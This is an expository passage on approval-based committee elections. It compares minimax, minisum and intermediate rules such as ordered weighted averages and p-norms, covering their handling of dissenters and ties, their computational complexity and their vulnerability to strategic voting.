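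In the earlier problem of classifying data points from several people's labels, suppose the rule must label exactly k points positive, as when a bank with money for k loans sorts applications. The theorem again gives an infinite ratio, even for a lottery over strongly group-strategyproof rules. Each rule in the lottery sometimes overrides a unanimous labelling, so the expected error is positive in an election where the optimum is zero.

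The result changes if everyone's true labels have exactly k positives. A dictator then has a single favourite outcome, so she can't help anyone else without hurting herself, and dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof. For committees, this would require that every voter truly approves exactly k candidates. Telling voters to write k names would not remove the indifference of those who approve more or fewer.

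The same distinction explains the result for facility location. If a facility can go only at certain points of a network, no strongly group-strategyproof rule has a finite ratio for either the largest or the total distance in general. If it can go wherever people live, dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof and has a finite ratio, because the dictator's own location is her only favourite. Removing the size limit on committees has the same effect, but it still requires a dictator. Aradhye and Peters prove that with at least four voters and three candidates, no unanimous rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike is strongly group-strategyproof, even when any set of candidates can win.

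## What are the objections to minimax, and do rules between the two answer them?

The three main objections to minimax are that a single dissenter can overturn a nearly unanimous vote, that many committees often tie, and that voters who approve many candidates have more influence than voters who approve few. Rules between minisum and minimax limit the power of a lone dissenter and break many ties, but they still favour voters who approve many candidates. With few exceptions, they are also NP-hard to compute and open to manipulation.

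### One dissenter against twenty

Amanatidis and colleagues consider the first objection more serious than NP-hardness. In the earlier example from their paper, twenty voters cast 1100 and one casts 0011. If there are two seats, minimax gives one to each side, so a single voter decides half the committee. Without a size limit, 0000 and 1111 also tie for first, since they are at distance 2 from every voter. A large electorate nearly always includes someone whose views are the opposite of the majority's, so Amanatidis and colleagues suggest that minimax may suit only very small groups.

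Electowiki's *Minimax approval* gives an example with six seats. A hundred voters approve {a, b, c}, another hundred approve {d, e, f}, and one approves {g, h, i}. Minimax elects two candidates from each list, which puts every voter at distance 5 but lets one voter out of 201 fill a third of the seats.

One possible reply is to use proximity weights, which give more influence to ballots that many voters cast or that are close to other ballots. If twenty voters cast 1100 and one casts 0011, the ballot 1100 has 400 times the weight of 0011, and 1100 wins.

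This protection depends on the majority casting identical ballots. Suppose there are 12 seats, twenty voters approve the same 12 candidates, and one voter approves 12 others. The weights are again in the ratio 400 to 1, and the majority wins every seat. If each of the twenty also approves one further candidate whom nobody else supports, the ratio falls to 500 to 63. The largest weighted distance is then the dissenter's, 24 · 63 = 1,512, if the majority's 12 candidates all win. If one of them loses a seat to a candidate the dissenter approves, the largest is each majority voter's, 3 · 500 = 1,500. The weighted rule minimizes the largest weighted distance, so it gives the dissenter a seat.

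Ballots in real elections vary at least this much. In the Game Theory Society election, the weighted rule would have elected the least approved of the 24 candidates.

### Ties

Amanatidis and colleagues illustrate the second objection with five coauthors who must answer four yes-or-no questions about their paper, such as whether to meet in person. Their ballots are 1100, 0100, 1001, 1110 and 0011. A majority vote on each question gives 1100, which goes against the fifth coauthor on all four. Amanatidis and colleagues consider this unfair in such a small group, and minimax avoids it.

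But minimax rules out very little else. An outcome has a largest distance of 4 only if it is the exact opposite of somebody's ballot, which is true of five outcomes. The other eleven all tie at 3. (The paper lists ten of them and omits 0000.)

More voters can make minimax less decisive. Sivarajan (2016), in *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, describes an election with 1,000 voters, four candidates and two seats, in which each voter approves two candidates. At least ten voters choose each of the six possible pairs. Whichever pair wins, some voters approve exactly the two losers and are at distance 4 from the winning committee, so all six committees tie. With a million voters, ten candidates and two seats, Sivarajan says all 45 possible committees would probably tie.

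In a large electorate, then, the second objection can replace the first. A lone dissenter has power only while some committee has no complete opponent. Once every committee has one, all committees tie under minimax, and the tie-breaking rule decides the election.

One remedy is to compare the remaining distances as well. *Properties of Egalitarian Sequences of Committees* (2025) studies a rule that first maximises the lowest score among the voters, then the second lowest, and so on. The equivalent for distances is to minimise the largest, then the second largest, and so on. For the five coauthors, this reduces the eleven tied outcomes to two, 1000 and 1101. This rule also guarantees Pareto efficiency, since a committee that is closer to some voter and no farther from the rest always ranks higher. But it doesn't answer the objection about the lone dissenter, because it always elects a minimax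 committee.

### Long ballots

A voter who approves p candidates, y of whom win, is at distance p + k − 2y from the k-member committee. If she adds two losing candidates to her ballot, she needs one more approved winner to stay at the same distance. Minimax therefore tends to give more seats to voters with longer ballots.

An extreme case is a voter who approves all m candidates. She is at distance m − k from every committee of size k, so she has expressed no preference among them, but she can still set the maximum. Suppose there are ten candidates and two seats, twenty voters approve only a and b, and one voter approves everybody. Her distance is always 8, and nobody else's is above 4. All 45 committees therefore tie, including those with only candidates the other twenty voters reject. Here {a, b} wins under both the lexicographic rule and proximity weights.

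Neither remedy removes the general advantage of long ballots. Suppose there are two seats, one voter approves only a, and another approves b, c, d, e and f. The committee {a, b} gives each voter one approved winner, but the distances are 1 and 5. {b, c} gives the first voter no approved winners and the second voter two, but both distances are 3, so minimax elects {b, c} or another pair from the second voter's list.

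Whether this is a flaw depends on what a voter means by approving many options. If she approves five proposals in a referendum and all five could pass, each rejection is a real loss to her. If she approves five candidates for two seats, at least three must lose, and she may mean only that any two would satisfy her. The objection therefore applies mainly to committees of fixed size.

### Distance or the number of approved winners?

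One alternative is to maximise the number of winners approved by the voter who approves the fewest. In the last example, this rule elects candidate a and one of the second voter's candidates. In *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules*, Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues study a broader class of rules that judge a committee by the lowest score any voter gives it.

Caragiannis and colleagues note that, for a single voter, having more approved winners is equivalent to being at a smaller distance from the committee. The two group objectives can disagree only when voters approve different numbers of candidates, because otherwise p + k is the same for everyone.

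Even when the two objectives agree on the best committee, they differ greatly in how well a fast algorithm can approximate them. Deciding whether some committee gives every voter at least one approved winner is the NP-hard hitting set problem from earlier. If such a committee exists, the best possible minimum is at least 1, so an algorithm with any finite approximation ratio must return a committee whose minimum is above zero. Such an algorithm would therefore solve the hitting set problem, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

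*Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022) shows that the problem remains hard even if the algorithm may miss the best minimum by a small fixed amount. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (2014) also uses the hitting set problem to give strong evidence that the running time of any exact test must grow steeply with the number of seats.

Minimax, by contrast, has the approximation scheme of Byrka and Sornat, which comes as close to the optimum as we like. The difference comes from the constant p + k in the distance. With 12 seats and ballots of 12 names, a voter with no approved winner is at distance 24 and a voter with one is at distance 22. The first distance is only about 9 percent larger, although the first voter has no representation. A good approximation guarantee for minimax therefore does not ensure that every voter gets an approved winner,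 even when that is possible.

### Weighting distances by rank

Amanatidis and colleagues propose a family of rules with minisum at one end and minimax at the other. For each committee, we sort the voters' distances from largest to smallest, d_1 ≥ d_2 ≥ … ≥ d_n. The rule has a fixed list of weights w_1, …, w_n, which are at least zero and add up to 1, and elects a committee that minimizes

w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_n d_n

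This is called an ordered weighted average. Each weight applies to a position in the sorted list, not to a particular voter, so a voter can have a large weight for one committee and a small one for another. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) give minimax, and equal weights give minisum. Amanatidis and colleagues focus on weights that never increase down the list, so that worse-off voters count at least as much as better-off ones.

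The weights 6/16, 4/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 1/16 apply to the five coauthors. The table shows the best outcomes, with scores multiplied by 16.

| Outcome | Distances, largest first | Sum | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 and 1101 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 35 |
| 1100 | 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 37 |
| 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 10 | 37 |
| 0100 and 1110 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 38 |

Two outcomes, 1000 and 1101, tie for the win instead of eleven. Each differs from the majority's choice on one question, which gives the fifth coauthor one answer she wants. Each outcome's sum of distances is only 1 above the minimum.

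The improvement disappears if exactly two answers must be yes. Then 1100, 1010 and 0101 tie at 37, so the outcome that goes against the fifth coauthor on every question is again among the winners. (The paper names 1001 as the winner, but its score is 40.) These rules also don't eliminate ties in general. Minisum without a size limit always has a unique winner if the number of voters is odd. Amanatidis and colleagues show that this isn't true of a rule that averages only the largest distances, where the number of tied winners can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

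### How large must a minority be?

Another way to move from minisum towards minimax is to raise each distance to a power p before adding. The rule then minimizes the sum of d(P_i, K)^p over all voters i, or equivalently its p-th root, the p-norm of the distances. With p = 1 this is minisum. As p grows, the largest distances dominate the sum, and the rule approaches minimax.

Sivarajan recommends p = 2 or p = 3 and applies them to the 1,000-voter election. The numbers of voters who approve each pair are 500 for {a, b}, 100 for {a, c}, 10 for {a, d}, 20 for {b, c}, 20 for {b, d} and 350 for {c, d}. Minisum elects {a, b} and leaves 350 voters without an approved winner. With p = 2 or p = 3, {a, c} wins and leaves only 20. From p = 4 on, {b, c} wins and leaves only 10. (The paper puts this change at p = 3, but its own figures show {a, c} still ahead there.)

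When every voter approves exactly k candidates, a rule with a large finite p elects the committee with the fewest voters who approve none of its members, as the Chamberlin–Courant rule does. This is much more decisive than minimax, which ties all six committees in this election.

We can compare how these rules treat minorities by varying the number of dissenters in the earlier election with 21 voters and two seats. Suppose g voters approve {c, d} and the rest approve {a, b}. Electing {a, b} puts the g dissenters at distance 4 and everyone else at 0. A compromise, with one winner from each pair, puts everyone at distance 2. Under an ordered weighted average, the compromise wins if the first g weights add up to more than one half. Under a p-norm, it wins if g/n is greater than 1/2^p. The table shows the smallest minority that gets a compromise under each rule.

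| Rule | Dissenters needed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 1 |
| p-norm with p = 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the seven largest distances | 4 |
| p-norm with p = 2 | 6 |
| Weights proportional to 21, 20, …, 1 | 7 |
| Proximity-weighted minimax | 9 |
| Minisum | No compromise at any size |

All the rules between the two extremes answer the first objection in this election, but they differ in which minorities they give a seat. An organisation that adopts one of them has to decide which minorities deserve a seat when it sets the weights or the power.

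The choice is easiest to see in the rule that minimizes the sum of the c largest distances. In the table, it compromises only when there are more than c/2 dissenters. A similar guarantee holds in every election without a limit on committee size: a candidate always wins if fewer than c/2 voters fail to approve her. A majority of any c voters approves such a candidate, so electing her lowers the total distance of every group of c voters, including the group that is farthest away.

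Amanatidis and colleagues consider a different response, a rule that ignores the dissenters by dropping a fixed number of the largest distances and adding up the rest. Its drawback is that it disregards the people minimax was designed to protect. A fast algorithm for the rule tries every set of voters it could ignore, runs minisum on the others, and keeps the committee with the smallest total. With 161 voters and two to ignore, this takes 12,880 minisum elections.

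None of the intermediate rules with non-increasing weights removes the advantage of long ballots. With the ballots {a} and {b, c, d, e, f}, the committee {a, b} is at distance 1 from the first ballot and 5 from the second, while {b, c} is at distance 3 from both. Minisum ranks these committees equally. Any rule that gives the larger distance more weight than the smaller one ranks {b, c} higher, and so does any p-norm with p above 1.

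### Computing the intermediate rules

Rules close to minisum are harder to compute than minisum. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that with k seats, minimizing the sum of the c largest distances is NP-hard for every c from 1 to n − 1, which includes the rule that leaves out only the smallest distance.

For elections without a size limit, their proof starts with ballots on which exactly half the voters approve each candidate. Each candidate then adds n/2 to the total distance whether she wins or loses, so every committee has the same total. The proof next reverses every ballot. A voter at distance d from a committee moves to distance m − d, so the farthest voter becomes the nearest, and hers is the distance left out in the reversed election. Because the total is constant, the remaining sum is smallest when the omitted distance is largest, which happens when the farthest voter's original distance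 is smallest. Solving the reversed election therefore solves minimax for the original ballots, and Amanatidis and colleagues show that minimax is NP-hard even when exactly half the voters approve each candidate.

*On Computing Centroids According to the p-Norms of Hamming Distance Vectors* (Chen, Hermelin and Sorge, 2018) similarly proves that the p-norm problem is NP-hard for every fixed rational p above 1, with or without a fixed number of seats. Its lower bounds on running time also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the NP-hardness result does not.

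These rules can be approximated about as well as minimax. For the sum of the c largest distances, Amanatidis and colleagues extend the linear program for minimax by adding a condition for every group of c voters. There may be too many groups to list, but an algorithm can check all the conditions by sorting the voters' fractional distances and adding up the c largest. Electing the k candidates with the largest values in the program's solution gives an approximation ratio of at most 2. For p-norms without a size limit, Chen and colleagues obtain a ratio of 2 by electing the ballot with the smallest p-norm of distances to the others.

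Minisum is a good approximation for most of the family. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that the earlier bounds of 3 and n/c for the c largest distances extend to any non-increasing weights, with n · w_1 replacing n/c. The second bound holds because a committee's weighted score is at most w_1 times its sum of distances, since no weight exceeds w_1, and at least its average distance, since larger distances get larger weights. With weights proportional to n, n − 1, …, 1, this bound is 2n/(n + 1), always below 2. For the five coauthors, minisum's ratio is only 37/35.

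Exact computation is also practical for elections of moderate size. Ponce, Puerto and colleagues (2018), in *Mathematical Programming formulations for the efficient solution of the k-sum approval voting*, use integer programming to find the committee with the smallest sum of the c largest distances. Their best formulation minimizes c · t plus the amounts by which voters' distances exceed a threshold t, which avoids listing groups of voters. For distances of 5, 2, 1 and 0 and c = 2, a threshold of 2 gives the minimum, 2 · 2 + 3 = 7, which is the sum of the two largest distances.

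Ponce and colleagues solved 22,750 randomly generated elections without a size limit. With 50 voters and 30 to 60 candidates, each with the same chance of approval from every voter, the threshold formulation took 0.13 seconds on average. A formulation based on groups took 66 seconds. With 150 voters and 60 candidates, the average rose to 210 seconds, and the slowest election took almost two hours. With 50 and 100 voters, the linear program's lower bound was never more than about 3 percent below the true optimum, although in theory the optimum can be almost twice the bound. Elections took longest to solve when c was between the extremes, so a compromise rule can be slower to compute than minimax. With 100 voters, the hardest cases had c between about 10 and 30.

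### Manipulating the intermediate rules

In 2015 Amanatidis and colleagues knew of no strategyproof rule in their family except minisum. Their four-voter example shows why moving away from minisum causes trouble. There is no size limit, and the ballots are {b}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, c, d}. Each of these four sets, if elected, has distances 2, 1, 1 and 0, so they tie under any weights. Suppose the tie-breaking rule elects {b, c, d}. The first voter, who wants only b, can report {a} instead:

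| Committee | Distances after the lie, largest first |
|---|---|
| {b} | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| {b, c} and {b, d} | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| {b, c, d} | 4, 1, 1, 0 |

All four committees still have the same sum, so they tie under minisum. With any non-increasing weights where w_1 is greater than w_4, {b} is the only winner, because its distances are the most equal. The liar's true distance falls from 2 to 0. So a rule that favors equality lets a voter gain by exaggerating how badly she is doing.

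Barrot and colleagues showed in 2017 that, in elections without a size limit, every rule with non-increasing weights and a fixed order for breaking ties can be manipulated if its result ever differs from minisum's. Breaking ties by a fair lottery does not prevent this. If the number of voters is odd, a rule can have slightly different weights from minisum and still be strategyproof, because it always elects the same committee. With five voters, for example, the weights 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 always produce the majority's choice, as minisum does. This happens whenever the weights before the middle one add up to less than the rest.

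Their theorem does not cover committees of fixed size. The 2015 results do, but they leave out weights that are equal except near the end of the list. A small example, which is not in either paper, shows that even the rule that ignores only the smallest distance is not strategyproof. Suppose there is one seat and the ballots are {a}, {a, c, d}, {b, e} and {b, f}. The three largest distances add up to 7 for b and at least 8 for everyone else, so b wins. If the first voter reports {a, e, f} instead, the total is 8 for a and at least 9 for everyone else, so she gets the only candidate she approves. Adding e and f to her ballot raises her distance from a from 0 to 2, but the rule still ignores that distance, so a's total stays at 8. Her distance from b rises from 2 to 4, which does count, so b's total rises to 9. The example extends to any larger electorate by adding voters who approve everybody.

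In simulations by Barrot and colleagues, the share of elections open to manipulation rose almost steadily as the rules moved from minisum to minimax, but fell slightly near minimax when the electorate had two large camps. Other factors also mattered. A rule with linearly decreasing weights was about as open to manipulation as one that averages the larger half of the distances, even though the first is closer to minisum.
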